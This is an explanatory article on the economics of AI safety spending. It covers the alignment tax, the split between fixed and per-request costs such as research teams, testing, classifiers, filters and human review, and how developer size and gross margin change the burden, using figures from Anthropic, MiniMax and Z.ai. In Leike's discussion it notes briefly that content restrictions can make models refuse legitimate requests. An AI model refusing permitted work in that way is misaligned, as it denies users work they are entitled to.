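# Fixed and per-unit AI safety costs, and how a developer's size changes their burden

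## What safety costs are and what developer size means

AI developers spend money, staff time and computing power on making their systems safe. They test each new model before release, filter users' requests and the model's answers, and pay researchers to study how models go wrong. A common economic claim is that large developers can bear these costs more easily than small ones. This is true of a research team, because its salaries are the same whether the model answers a million requests a day or a billion, so a developer with more users pays less per user. But the cost of a filter that runs on every request rises with the number of requests, so a developer that grows tenfold pays roughly ten times as much for it. How much size helps therefore depends on how much of a developer's safety spending stays the same as usage grows.

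### The alignment tax

Writers on AI safety call this cost an alignment tax, or safety tax. The discussion site LessWrong defines it as the extra cost of ensuring that an AI system is aligned (roughly, that it pursues what people intend), relative to the cost of building an unaligned alternative. The definition includes developer time, extra computation and lost performance, so much of the tax is not money. At one extreme, there is no tax, and nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system because the aligned one performs just as well. At the other, alignment destroys all of the system's performance, so the only choice is between an unaligned system and none. According to the site, real systems will probably fall somewhere between. It also credits the researcher Paul Christiano with two ways of dealing with the tax: companies and governments can be willing to accept it, or researchers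 can find ways to reduce it.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives an example near the upper end, the proposal to build nothing beyond 2010-level AI. Its tax is prohibitive because newer systems are so useful that many actors would keep building them anyway.

Machine-learning papers often use the term more narrowly. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as the general performance a model loses when developers train it further on safety data. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) distinguishes the data or computation needed to bring a model's failures below a target from the capability lost in the process, and uses "alignment tax" only for the lost capability. Judging which companies can afford safety requires the broader meaning, because benchmark scores don't measure spending on salaries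 and filtering.

The safety tax on a system depends partly on how much risk its developer accepts, so two developers with equally capable models can face different taxes. The essay *safety tax functions* draws a separate curve for each level of risk that a developer might tolerate, showing how much safety investment that level requires as capabilities grow.

### Three taxes and why companies avoid them

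Jan Leike, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, divided the alignment tax into three types in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. The performance tax is the loss of quality compared with an unaligned baseline. The development tax is the effort and expense of aligning the model, including researchers' time, computation and payments to the people who rate its answers. The time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time needed to turn a trained model into an aligned one.

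Each of these discourages adoption even when a developer has no competitors. Customers value a weaker model less, high development costs deter the investment, and each day of delay loses sales to customers who would have paid for the unaligned version. Competition strengthens the effect, because customers who care about the affected capability can move to a rival. Leike thought, without offering a measurement, that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in such a market, since business customers can easily switch between companies' models. His example was OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with more conservative restrictions than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was used less. He called this only a correlation, because the products differed in other ways. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that developers are more likely to adopt a safety training method that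 is simple to build in and barely reduces general capability.

Leike also proposed a way to express lost quality as extra computation. Suppose alignment makes a model worse at some task, and the developer compensates by generating two answers every time and keeping the better one. This doubles the computation, so the tax is 100%. In Leike's second case, the developer generates four answers on 10% of tasks, which he puts at a 40% tax. If only the extra computation counts, as in his first case, the tax should be 30%, because three of the four answers are extra. The conversion is still useful because it turns a vague loss of quality into a cost that recurs with every request.

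The performance tax can also be negative. On average, people preferred the answers of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, to those of the GPT-3 base model, even when InstructGPT had 1.3 billion parameters and GPT-3 had 175 billion. A smaller model needs less computation per answer, so alignment training made useful answers cheaper in this case. Leike cautioned that the comparison left out content restrictions, which may impose their own tax when a model refuses legitimate requests.

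Leike guessed that InstructGPT's development tax was 5–20% of what GPT-3 had cost to develop. Most of that effort did not depend on the model's size, and aligning a model ten times smaller would have taken about as much work. A small company with a small model therefore cannot expect a proportionately small cost, though Leike added that in practice larger models justify larger alignment teams. The process also took time, about nine months for GPT-3 and later about three, once OpenAI could reuse code and data. He did not expect such savings to last, because models that do work too hard for people to evaluate would need new alignment methods.

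Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, similarly distinguishes three ways a system can be competitive. It is performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as competing systems, cost-competitive if it costs no more to build or operate, and date-competitive if it arrives no later. If a safety measure reduces one of these, how much that matters depends on the contest. In a race where the first very capable system wins control, a project that finishes 100 days late loses, even if its system is twice as capable at half the price. In a slow economic contest among many systems, the same delay hardly matters, and cost and performance decide the outcome.

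Neither scheme separates costs by how they change as usage grows. Kokotajlo's cost-competitiveness combines the cost of building a system with the cost of operating it. A company with a billion users can spread the building cost across all of them, but its operating costs may still rise with usage.

### Fixed, average and marginal cost

A fixed cost does not change with usage within the period considered. Average cost is the total cost divided by the number of units served, and marginal cost is the cost of serving one more unit. In AI, the unit may be a request or a token (a small piece of text that a model reads or writes). Most of the marginal cost is inference, the computation of running a trained model to answer requests. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers.

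Two hypothetical developers each charge 2 cents per request. Each request costs them 1 cent for inference and a tenth of a cent for a safety filter. Each developer also spends $1 million a year on an identical safety research team.

| | Small developer | Large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per year | 100 million | 10 billion |
| Revenue | $2 million | $200 million |
| Inference | $1 million | $100 million |
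| Filter | $0.1 million | $10 million |
| Gross margin | 45% | 45% |
| Safety team | $1 million | $1 million |
| Safety team per request | 1 cent | 0.01 cent |
| Left after all of these | a loss of $0.1 million | $89 million |

The cost of the research team ruins the small developer but barely affects the large one. The filter lowers both developers' gross margins from 50% to 45%, even though the large developer has a hundred times the volume. The large developer spends ten times as much on filtering as on research, while the small developer spends ten times as much on research as on filtering.

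Marginal cost also matters because it affects how much a company decides to sell. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models companies that pay an AI provider for access to its model. A fee per token raises the cost of each additional sale, so the companies produce less and use the model less. A flat subscription fee reduces their profits but does not change how much they produce.

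The same percentage increase in serving costs can threaten a developer or barely affect it, depending on its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, took in $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.38 billion on serving paying customers, which left 85% of revenue. A year earlier it had taken in $1.16 billion and spent $1.02 billion, which left 12%. If a safety filter had added 10% to those serving costs and prices had stayed the same, it would have consumed almost 9% of revenue in the first half of 2025, cutting the margin to about 3%, but only about 1.5% of revenue in the first half of 2026.

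That improvement can't be credited to size alone. Anthropic was short of computing capacity throughout, and Tom's Hardware infers that the shortage held serving costs down. But the company's growth clearly did spread its total computing bill, including research, over more sales. The bill nearly quadrupled but fell from 201% of revenue to 55%, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026).

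Serving a unit of prose or code costs only a fraction of a cent, but Anthropic's serving costs added up to 88% of its revenue in the first half of 2025. Tsoy's model assumes that inference costs grow in proportion to tokens, which is more realistic for this purpose than treating them as negligible, as some writers do. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), for example, describes AI as a business with high fixed costs in which the marginal cost of a unit of prose or code approaches zero. If serving costs were negligible, a large enough volume would make almost any safety cost negligible per unit.

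The cost of a safety measure also depends on the period considered. Anthropic buys computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports the company's warning that many of its infrastructure costs are fixed while its revenue depends largely on use. Within a single quarter, a filter may add nothing to the company's spending, because the chips are already paid for. But if those chips are fully occupied, the filter still costs the company sales. An overhead of 10% on every request would reduce the number of requests a full data centre can answer by about 9% until the company could buy more capacity.

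### Four meanings of size

A "large developer" can be large in volume served, revenue, research budget or market share. Volume, counted in requests or tokens, determines the fixed cost per unit and the total of all per-unit costs. Revenue is the money available to pay both kinds of cost. A research budget covers training and experiments, and a company can have a large one, often from investors, before it has many customers. Market share, a company's portion of all sales or users in a market, affects whether it can raise prices without losing customers.

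OpenAI and Anthropic show that a developer can have far more users than another without having far more revenue. Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users in December 2026, of whom just over 100 million paid. Anthropic had disclosed about 40 million customers. Yet Mediasat puts Anthropic's latest quarterly revenue at $17 billion and OpenAI's at $10 billion. Anthropic's figure is consistent with the $33 billion for the first nine months of 2026 in Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). OpenAI's figure relies on press accounts of a remark by its chief financial officer, and a "customer" can be a company with thousands of users, so the ratios are rough. But even if OpenAI's revenue were twice as high, it would be only about 1.2 times Anthropic's, while OpenAI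 has about 30 times as many weekly users as Anthropic has customers.

The main reason is who the customers are. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* (2026) attributes Anthropic's lead in revenue to its popularity with businesses, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) explains that many of its customers pay by the token. A company that serves mostly free users can spread its safety team's salaries over a very large number of people, but it must also filter all their requests, and only a small minority of them pay for a subscription. Such a company may therefore handle a huge volume of requests but have only an ordinary ability to fund a per-request safety measure. User counts are a loose guide to volume, because someone who has a model write software all day uses far more tokens than someone who asks it one question a week.

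A developer's research budget can exceed its revenue. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent at least $1.20 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2025, slightly more than its customers paid it. A company in that position can afford a safety team and extensive testing but have almost no margin to pay for filters.

Market share depends on how it is measured. Google reported a billion monthly users for its Gemini app in August 2026, and Meta claimed more than a billion for its assistant in autumn 2025. According to TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* (2026), neither figure is directly comparable with ChatGPT's, which counts weekly users. Ranking developers by revenue would also give a different result.

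### Why per-unit costs matter for risk

A developer that pays for a safety measure on every request must charge more, earn less or offer a worse product than rivals that skip it, so competition can favour whoever leaves the measure out. The essay *can the safety tax be highly concentrated* calls this the standard objection to safety measures that need a lot of computation. Customers may not reward the careful company, because much of the harm falls on other people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats this as a market failure, in which companies have too little incentive to prevent damage to third parties. Anthropic's own prospectus warns that the rest of the industry may not adopt similar safety measures, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the document as a refusal to slow down unless the others do too. Competition can also increase investment in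 safety. In Tsoy's model, companies that build products on a provider's AI generally respond to competition by investing more in safety than would maximise their industry's joint profit, because fewer accidents mean lower costs, and a company with lower costs earns more partly at its rivals' expense. The model covers everyday errors but not catastrophes. Kokotajlo worried about careful systems losing to careless ones, but thought it plausible that cutting corners gains little, in which case careful systems would be at a disadvantage only under extremely intense competition over cost and performance.

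## Which safety costs are fixed and which grow with use

One way to sort safety costs is to imagine doubling one thing about a developer while everything else stays the same. If its users send twice as many requests, the research team's salaries don't change, but the cost of a filter that checks every request doubles. A developer that releases twice as many models a year must pay for twice as much testing, and one with twice as many customers has twice as many identities to check. If revenue doubles, a policy that drives away 1% of sales costs twice as much.

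Whether a safety cost is fixed depends on how much the developer would have to spend to keep the same level of protection as use grows, though it may choose to spend more. According to Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, a reasonable developer will spend more on safety as it becomes more capable, if each gain in capability is worth less to it than the last. A growing company may well hire more safety researchers, but their salaries are still a fixed cost if it could double its traffic without hiring anyone.

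### The cost function

A developer's safety costs for a year add up as follows:

Total = F + (cost per release × releases) + (cost per customer × customers) + (cost per unit × units) + (share of revenue lost × revenue)

- F is the fixed cost. It includes the salaries of research staff and most of the cost of weight security, which means protecting the files that make up a trained model from theft. Weight security costs more if the company runs its models at more sites, but not if those sites answer more requests.
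- The cost per release is mainly the cost of testing a new model before launch.
- The cost per customer includes identity checks.
- The cost per unit includes runtime filters and longer reasoning, in which the model generates extra tokens before it answers.
- The share of revenue lost covers customers who leave because the model refuses their requests, and sales that a delay postpones or hands to a rival. Revenue here means what the developer would have earned without the safety measure.

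Suppose a developer serves 10 billion requests a year and earns $200 million from them. It spends $1 million on a safety team, tests four new models a year at $500,000 each, runs a filter at 0.1 cents per request, checks a million customers at $1 each, and loses 1% of its revenue to refusals. In millions of dollars, the total is 1 + 2 + 10 + 1 + 2 = 16, or 0.16 cents per request. If requests, customers and revenue all double, the total rises to $29 million and the cost per request falls to 0.145 cents. Further growth spreads the $3 million for the team and testing over more requests, but the other costs grow in proportion, so the cost per request never falls below 0.13 cents. A developer with a hundredth of the requests, customers and revenue would pay about $3.1 million for the same measures, almost all of it for the team and testing.

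Writers on AI safety don't always use "marginal cost" to mean the cost of one more request, which excludes salaries and testing. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) applies the term to the whole safety tax, which can include both.

Use can grow much faster than the number of customers. The Indian Express reports that a group of customers who had spent $100 on Claude a year earlier were spending roughly $900 by September 2026. Anthropic has no reason to check these customers' identities again when they use Claude more, but each additional request adds to the cost of running a filter.

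Identity checks cost a company more relative to its revenue when it has many small customers. According to the research company Sacra, about 11,900 large customers contributed $26.1 billion, or 74%, of Anthropic's revenue in the year to September 2026, and about 40 million smaller ones contributed the rest. That is about $2.2 million per large customer and $230 per small one. If Anthropic spent $5 on checking each small customer, the checks would cost $200 million, or about 2% of the revenue from those customers. It could spend $5,000 on checking each large customer for less than a third of that sum.

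Checks can also reduce sales. Mint reports that Anthropic estimates 5–7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were violating its terms of service. On revenue of $33 billion in the first nine months, that is $1.7–2.3 billion. If stricter checks excluded all of these customers, the lost sales could far exceed the cost of the checks. However, a company short of computing capacity could resell some of the capacity these customers had used.

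### Measures with more than one kind of cost

A developer pays once to train a classifier, a model that labels requests or answers as allowed or not, but pays for computation on every request the classifier checks. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained classifiers to detect attempts to obtain instructions for biological weapons. The fixed cost included using Claude models to generate about 70,000 training prompts, half harmful and half harmless.

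The running cost depends on how thoroughly the developer checks each request. Cunningham and colleagues also tried pairs of classifiers, in which a cheap one checks everything and passes only suspicious requests to an expensive one. The average cost is then:

Cost per request = cost of the first classifier + (share of requests passed on × cost of the second classifier)

If the first classifier costs 1% as much as answering a request and passes on 5% of requests to a second that costs as much as answering them, the overhead is 6%. Using the second classifier on every request would raise the overhead to 100%. The essay *can the safety tax be highly concentrated* applies the same arithmetic to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Making 0.1% of their actions 100 times as expensive raises the total cost by only about 10%, if the developer can tell which actions are dangerous.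 In both cases, selective treatment lowers the safety cost per unit, but the total safety cost still doubles when usage doubles.

The balance between fixed and per-unit costs also depends on how often a developer changes its rules. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) compares traditional classifiers with ones that reason. A traditional classifier learns from thousands of labelled examples and is cheap to run, but the developer has to retrain it whenever the rules change. A reasoning classifier reads the written rules with each item and works out whether the item breaks them. The developer can change the rules by editing the text, but each check takes more time and computation. If retraining cost $100,000 and reasoning added a hundredth of a cent per item, the reasoning classifier would be cheaper for a developer that checks fewer than a billion items between rule changes. A small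 developer might sensibly accept the higher running cost, while a large one would pay for the training.

In areas such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses small classifiers to pick out relevant content and a reasoning model to review it. When it launches a model, the company often starts with stricter rules and uses more computation for safety, up to 16% of the total in some launches. It then adjusts the rules as it learns more about the risks. Its safety cost per request may therefore be highest just after a release.

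The cost of human review of flagged traffic grows in steps. Suppose a filter flags one request in 100,000 and a reviewer can handle 200 alerts a day. One reviewer can then cover up to 20 million requests a day. A developer with a million requests a day pays a full salary for someone to read ten alerts, and that cost stays fixed until its traffic passes 20 million. A developer with 2 billion requests a day needs a hundred reviewers, so its review costs rise almost smoothly with traffic, like a per-unit cost.

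A developer can also shift this work to its customers. In June 2026, Anthropic announced that it would keep all customer data from its most capable models for 30 days to help detect cyberattacks, according to Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*. Storage is a per-unit cost, but Anthropic was worried about losing customers, "especially if competitors do not follow". It later let business customers keep the records in their own cloud storage. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) reports that the customer's staff now deal with the alerts, and nobody at Anthropic reads the records. This reduces the risk of lost sales and saves Anthropic the reviewers' salaries. But every customer now needs somebody to answer alerts, however few there are, so the combined cost could exceed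 that of one shared team. Many regulated companies preferred this anyway, because they already employ people with clearance to read their confidential material.

The cost of safety testing depends on how often a developer releases models and how capable they are. Mainstream economic models of research and development treat safety testing as a fixed cost or a temporary delay, according to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. That suits a product that a company tests once and sells for years, but developers replace AI models sooner. Anthropic disclosed that models released in the previous six months brought in over 80% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, as quoted in OnlyCFO's *Anthropic’s S-1*. A company in this position has to keep releasing and testing new models to maintain its sales.

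Gross margin doesn't reflect this, because Anthropic counts model development as research spending, not as a cost of serving customers. When OnlyCFO moved an arbitrary half of the research budget into that cost as an illustration, the calculated gross margin for the first half of 2026 fell from 85% to about 55.5%.

Testing can also become more expensive as models become more capable, because there are more dangerous abilities to look for. *Safety tax functions* suggests that the safety investment needed to keep risk constant typically rises to a peak as capabilities grow, then declines. A small developer with a very capable model needs much the same tests as a large developer. The expense can continue after launch. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes Anthropic's warning that it may discover capabilities only after deployment and have to withdraw, retrain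 or modify models "at significant expense".

Alignment research is a fixed cost if its results carry over to later models, and partly a per-release cost if they don't. Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* considers both possibilities for research done by AI systems. If the systems find a solution that works for all future models, the cost occurs only once. If each generation needs new work, the cost recurs but may still be affordable. Suppose the research would normally use computation worth 1% of the new model's development cost. A 1,000% alignment tax on the systems doing the research would raise that to only 11%. Leike adds that this reasoning fails if the tax is much higher for each new generation, because the increases would compound.

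A pledge to spend a set share of computing power on safety grows with the company's computing bill. Anthropic's bill was $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025 and $8.95 billion a year later, according to Tom's Hardware. The cost of a hypothetical 5% pledge would have risen from about $117 million to $448 million, but fallen from 10% of revenue to less than 3%. However, a pledge of 5% of the computing power a company has on the day of the announcement is a fixed amount. A measure that slows the whole company also costs more as the company grows. Redwood Research gives the example of a measure as costly as slowing all of a developer's staff and computing by 20%.

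### How the period changes the answer

A company can't change the size of its safety team much within a month, because recruitment takes time and employees have contracts, but over two years it can double the team or close it. The team's salaries are therefore fixed in the short run and adjustable in the long run, although even then they don't have to rise with usage.

The cost of a filter can rise and then fall as the period considered gets longer. The filter adds little cost while the company has spare chips. Once all the chips are in use, the company may have to buy extra capacity at short notice. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic typically pays more per unit for capacity bought this way. Given a year or two, the company can order capacity in advance at the usual price.

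Removing a filter may also save little money at first. Anthropic owes Google and Amazon minimum payments regardless of how much computing power it uses, and its agreement with Amazon runs until April 2036. Removing the filter would free chips for other uses but wouldn't lower these payments. Anthropic's agreement with SpaceXAI is more flexible, because from early 2027 either side can end it with 90 days' notice.

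### Paying once to avoid paying on every request

Developers can often replace a recurring cost with a one-off cost. They can train a model to refuse dangerous requests so that it needs less filtering, or pay researchers to find a cheaper filter. This is more worthwhile for developers that handle more requests. If research costing $5 million saves 0.05 cents per request, a developer with 10 billion requests a year recovers the money in one year. A developer with 100 million requests a year would need a century, though it could avoid the expense if somebody else did the research and published it.

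Cunningham and colleagues looked for such a saving by testing probes, very small classifiers that read the internal activations of the model they guard. The main model computes these activations anyway, so a probe needs almost no extra computation. When paired with a compute-intensive classifier, the best probe cut computation by more than a factor of ten without significantly reducing accuracy. But the researchers hadn't tested it against attackers who tried to fool it, so the saving may come with weaker protection.

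Tsoy models the exchange between one-off and recurring costs mathematically. Companies in the model use an AI system that sometimes causes accidents, as when a travel agency's chatbot gives unqualified legal advice. The recurring cost is the cost of these accidents, which grows with use, and companies can reduce it with more safety training. A company's cost per unit of output is:

c = a + b / n^β

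Here n is the effective amount of safety-training data, b sets the size of the cost that more data can reduce, and β determines how quickly that cost falls as n grows. The remaining cost, a, includes ordinary production costs and any accident costs that would persist with perfect training. If β is 1/2, the company needs four times as much data to halve the reducible cost, and sixteen times as much to cut it to a quarter.

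The formula also shows how volume affects the choice of n. If the price of data is constant, a company minimises its combined spending on training and accidents by choosing n in proportion to its volume raised to the power 1/(1 + β). With β at 1/2, a company with eight times the volume buys four times the data and halves the reducible cost of accidents per unit. Its combined spending on training and reducible accident costs is four times as high, so it spends half as much per unit on these, but it still pays the irreducible accident cost a on every unit.

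Training often can't replace filtering completely. OpenAI trains its reasoning models directly on its safety policies but keeps its classifiers to catch what the training misses. This training can also raise running costs, because the model spends part of its reasoning on the policies. A classifier can reason from written rules instead of being trained on examples, but OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still perform better.

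Researchers also disagree somewhat about how safety training affects the main model. Tsoy assumes that more of it never makes the model less useful, partly because developers can mix in other training data to preserve its abilities. Cunningham and colleagues warn that training the main model to detect or resist dangerous requests risks side effects on its performance and makes it harder to patch. Tsoy's assumption seems too optimistic for a developer that has to respond quickly to new attacks, since the developer can update a separate filter without changing the main model. If the side effects drive customers away, the developer has replaced a per-unit cost with one proportional to revenue.

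Some misuse is visible only across many requests. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic told customers that the most sophisticated misuse is spread over several tasks, sessions and accounts. Someone with a stolen access key can send requests that each look ordinary. A model that evaluates each request separately will miss the pattern, however well it is trained, so the developer has to keep records of requests and examine them.

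The law can also prevent developers from replacing a per-unit cost with a fixed one. Redwood Research points out that governments may require specific safety measures. A developer legally required to filter every request can't avoid that cost by training its model better.

### Measures by cost type

| Measure | Main type of cost | What makes it rise | Complication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research staff | Fixed | A decision to hire | Recurs with each release if old methods stop working |
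| Weight security | Fixed | More sites running the model | Rises in steps as the company adds sites |
| Pre-release testing | Per-release | More releases, more capable models | Repairs or withdrawal after launch |
| Safety training of the main model | Per-release | More releases | Side effects can cost sales |
| Identity checks | Per-customer | More customers | Excluded customers take their revenue with them |
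| Runtime filters | Per-unit | More requests, or closer checking of each | Training costs, which can recur when the rules change |
| Human review | Per-unit, in steps | More flagged requests | Almost fixed at low volume |
| Longer reasoning | Per-unit | More requests, more reasoning on each | Slower answers can cost sales |
| Refusals | Revenue-proportional | Higher revenue, stricter rules | Customers differ in how much they mind |
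| Delay | Revenue-proportional | Higher revenue, longer delay | Customers who move to a rival may not return |
| Pledged share of computing power | Proportional to the computing bill | A larger computing bill | Fixed if the pledge covers only existing capacity |

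## Research, testing, security and audits: how volume spreads fixed costs

A developer that spends F a year on safety research and security, and s on filtering each request, pays F + sq in a year when it serves q requests. Dividing by q gives the cost of safety per request:

Safety cost per request = F/q + s

Only the fixed cost per request, F/q, falls as volume grows. Suppose the fixed programme (F) costs $50 million a year and each request (q) adds a safety cost (s) of 0.1 cents. A developer with 1 billion requests a year pays 5.1 cents per request, 5 cents of it for the fixed programme. With 10 billion requests it pays 0.6 cents, with 100 billion 0.15 cents, and with a trillion 0.105 cents. Growing from 1 billion to 10 billion requests saves 4.5 cents per request, while growing from 100 billion to a trillion saves less than 0.05 cents. Fixed costs therefore create a much larger gap between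 small and medium-sized developers than between medium-sized developers and the largest ones.

The fixed cost per request, F/q, equals the filter's cost per request, s, when q is F/s, which here is 50 billion requests. Above that volume, halving the filter's cost saves more per request than doubling the volume.

A per-release cost, such as testing, does not grow with usage, but a developer can spread it only over the requests that the model answers before a successor replaces it. Testing r models a year at a cost of T each adds rT to F. A small developer can reduce this burden by releasing models less often, at the risk of falling behind.

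A fixed cost also implies a minimum size. If a developer charges p per request and pays w for inference and s for per-request safety measures, each request leaves p − w − s, so the developer needs at least F/(p − w − s) requests to cover a fixed safety cost of F. At a price of 2 cents, with 1 cent for inference and 0.1 cents for a filter, it needs about 111 million requests a year to cover a safety team that costs $1 million. If the filter cost 0.5 cents, it would need 200 million. Per-unit costs therefore make fixed costs harder to cover, because they leave less from each sale.

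### Three companies' accounts

Revenue figures are easier to find than request counts, and they allow a similar calculation. As a share of revenue, the burden is:

Safety cost / revenue = F/revenue + overhead × (inference cost/revenue)

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry, compiled the spending of Anthropic and two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. The table applies two hypothetical safety measures to Epoch AI's figures. The first is a programme that costs $50 million a year, scaled to the months each column covers, and the second is a filter that adds 10% to inference costs.

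| US$ million | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first three quarters of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |
| Inference | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Computing for research and development | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| All expenses | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |
| Safety programme | 50 | 37.5 | 25 |
| Programme as a share of revenue | 1% | 71% | 93% |
| Programme as a share of expenses | 0.5% | 12% | 8% |
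| 10% inference overhead as a share of revenue | 6% | 7% | 3% |

The programme takes 64 times as large a share of revenue at MiniMax as at Anthropic, and 83 times as large a share at Z.ai. The overhead is about the same burden for Anthropic and MiniMax. It is lightest for Z.ai, the smallest of the three by revenue, because Z.ai spent only a third of its revenue on inference, compared with 60% at Anthropic and 72% at MiniMax.

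The filter would cost Anthropic $270 million, more than five times as much as the programme, while for MiniMax it would cost about a tenth as much as the programme. The two cost the same for a developer that spends $500 million a year on inference.

Epoch AI calls its estimates for Anthropic "somewhat speculative" because it took them from press reports of the company's finances. The IPO prospectus that Anthropic later filed provides a check. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026) gives 2025 revenue of nearly $4.6 billion and computing and infrastructure costs of $7.33 billion, compared with $6.8 billion in Epoch AI's two computing categories. Total operating expenses were $12.65 billion, much more than Epoch AI estimated, partly because of a $1.5 billion legal settlement that Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* lists among the 2025 costs. These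 differences barely affect the comparison, because $50 million is still about 1% of revenue.

The burden on small developers looks lighter when safety costs are compared with expenses rather than revenue. MiniMax spent 6 times its revenue and Z.ai spent 12 times, so investors were already paying for most of their spending. A safety research programme costing most of their revenue would add only about a tenth to their expenses. Such companies' ability to afford safety research depends more on their investors than on their customers.

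Anthropic's revenue in 2023 was $41 million, less than MiniMax earned in nine months of 2025, and its operating loss was $551 million, according to Financial Express. A $50 million programme would have cost 122% of Anthropic's revenue that year, but only 8% of its operating expenses. The same programme would have cost 13% of revenue in 2024, 1.1% in 2025 and about 0.1% of the $33 billion that Mint reports for the first nine months of 2026.

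### The gap in 2026

First-half 2026 figures are available for two of the three companies. MiniMax (2026) reported revenue of $116.6 million and a gross profit of $20.8 million. Anthropic's figures come from Tom's Hardware and Financial Express. The programme now costs $25 million, half of its annual budget.

| First half of 2026 | Anthropic | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $16,286 million | $116.6 million |
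| Direct cost of serving customers | $2,380 million | $95.8 million |
| Gross margin | 85% | 18% |
| Programme as a share of revenue | 0.15% | 21% |
| 10% inference overhead as a share of revenue | 1.5% | at most 8% |
| Overhead as a share of gross profit | 1.7% | at most 46% |
| Annual revenue at which gross profit would cover the programme | $59 million | $280 million |

MiniMax's overhead is an upper limit because its direct costs may include more than inference.

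The programme became a lighter burden for both companies, as expected from their growth. The overhead was almost equal for the two at first, but became more than five times as heavy for MiniMax as for Anthropic if MiniMax's direct costs are all inference. Volume alone can't explain that change, because the safety cost per unit divided by the price, s/p, doesn't depend on volume, q. Gross margin explains the change, because Anthropic's spending on inference fell to 15% of revenue.

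Gross margin also determines how much revenue a company needs to pay for a fixed programme. MiniMax keeps about 18 cents of each dollar before research and other expenses, so it needs $280 million in annual revenue to cover a $50 million programme. Adding the filter would raise that to about $520 million. Anthropic would need about $60 million with or without the filter. A small company with Anthropic's margin could therefore finance the programme much more easily than a company of the same size with MiniMax's.

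To match MiniMax's burden of 21% of revenue, Anthropic would have to spend about $3.5 billion on the programme in half a year. It could therefore run a safety programme a hundred times as large as MiniMax's and still spend a smaller share of its revenue.

MiniMax could nevertheless pay for the programme out of its savings. It held $1.32 billion in cash and similar assets at the end of June 2026, after an adjusted net loss of $293 million over six months. If it kept losing money at that rate, and each dollar of loss used up a dollar of cash, its savings would last about 27 months without the safety programme and 25 with it. A company with an uncertain future might not want to give up those two months.

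Volume can also grow much faster than revenue. MiniMax's chief executive, Yan Junjie, said that its customers used 20 times as many tokens in July 2026 as in January. The per-token share of a fixed cost would have fallen by 95%. The company's revenue in the first half of the year was about 2.4 times that of the previous six months. The periods don't match exactly, but the difference is large enough to suggest that the price per token fell steeply. For a developer in this position, the cost of a fixed-size safety team falls much faster per token than as a share of revenue.

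The gap extends beyond MiniMax. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. If all eight companies ran identical safety programmes, the six as a group would spend a share of their AI revenue about 30 times as high as the other two. This is an average, and the six differ widely. A firm with other businesses could also draw on those to fund safety work.

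### What research and testing cost

The $50 million programme is an assumption. Epoch AI's breakdown has categories for research computing, inference, staff and other expenses, but not safety. For Anthropic, Epoch AI could not separate staff from other expenses. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic does not disclose how it decides to split its computing between training, research and serving customers.

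Among Chinese companies, MiniMax spent $48 million on all its employees in three quarters, and Z.ai spent $72 million in half a year. At an assumed $500,000 per person, a hundred safety researchers would cost $50 million a year, which is 78% of MiniMax's annual staff bill and 35% of Z.ai's. Neither company would plausibly hire that many at its current size. Either could hire ten for $5 million a year, which is 7% of MiniMax's 2025 revenue and 9% of Z.ai's.

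A small developer's disadvantage therefore depends on how much useful work a small team can do. If ten researchers can adapt published methods to the company's own model, its fixed cost is small, but if keeping risk low takes a hundred people at any company, the small developer faces the full burden shown in the table. It could shrink the team to fit its revenue, so that safety took a similar share of revenue as at a large developer, but it would get less protection.

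Publications are another indirect sign of how much effort goes into safety. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) covers 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind. A language model estimated from each title whether the work was about safety. The safety share rose over time at OpenAI and slightly at DeepMind, but fell at Anthropic.

These trends can't be used to estimate spending. The analysis counts a blog post about a month's work the same as one about a year's work, and it compares front-page announcements with an index of papers. The decline at Anthropic may only mean that its product teams now publish more. A falling share is also compatible with rising safety spending, because the company's total research budget has grown so much.

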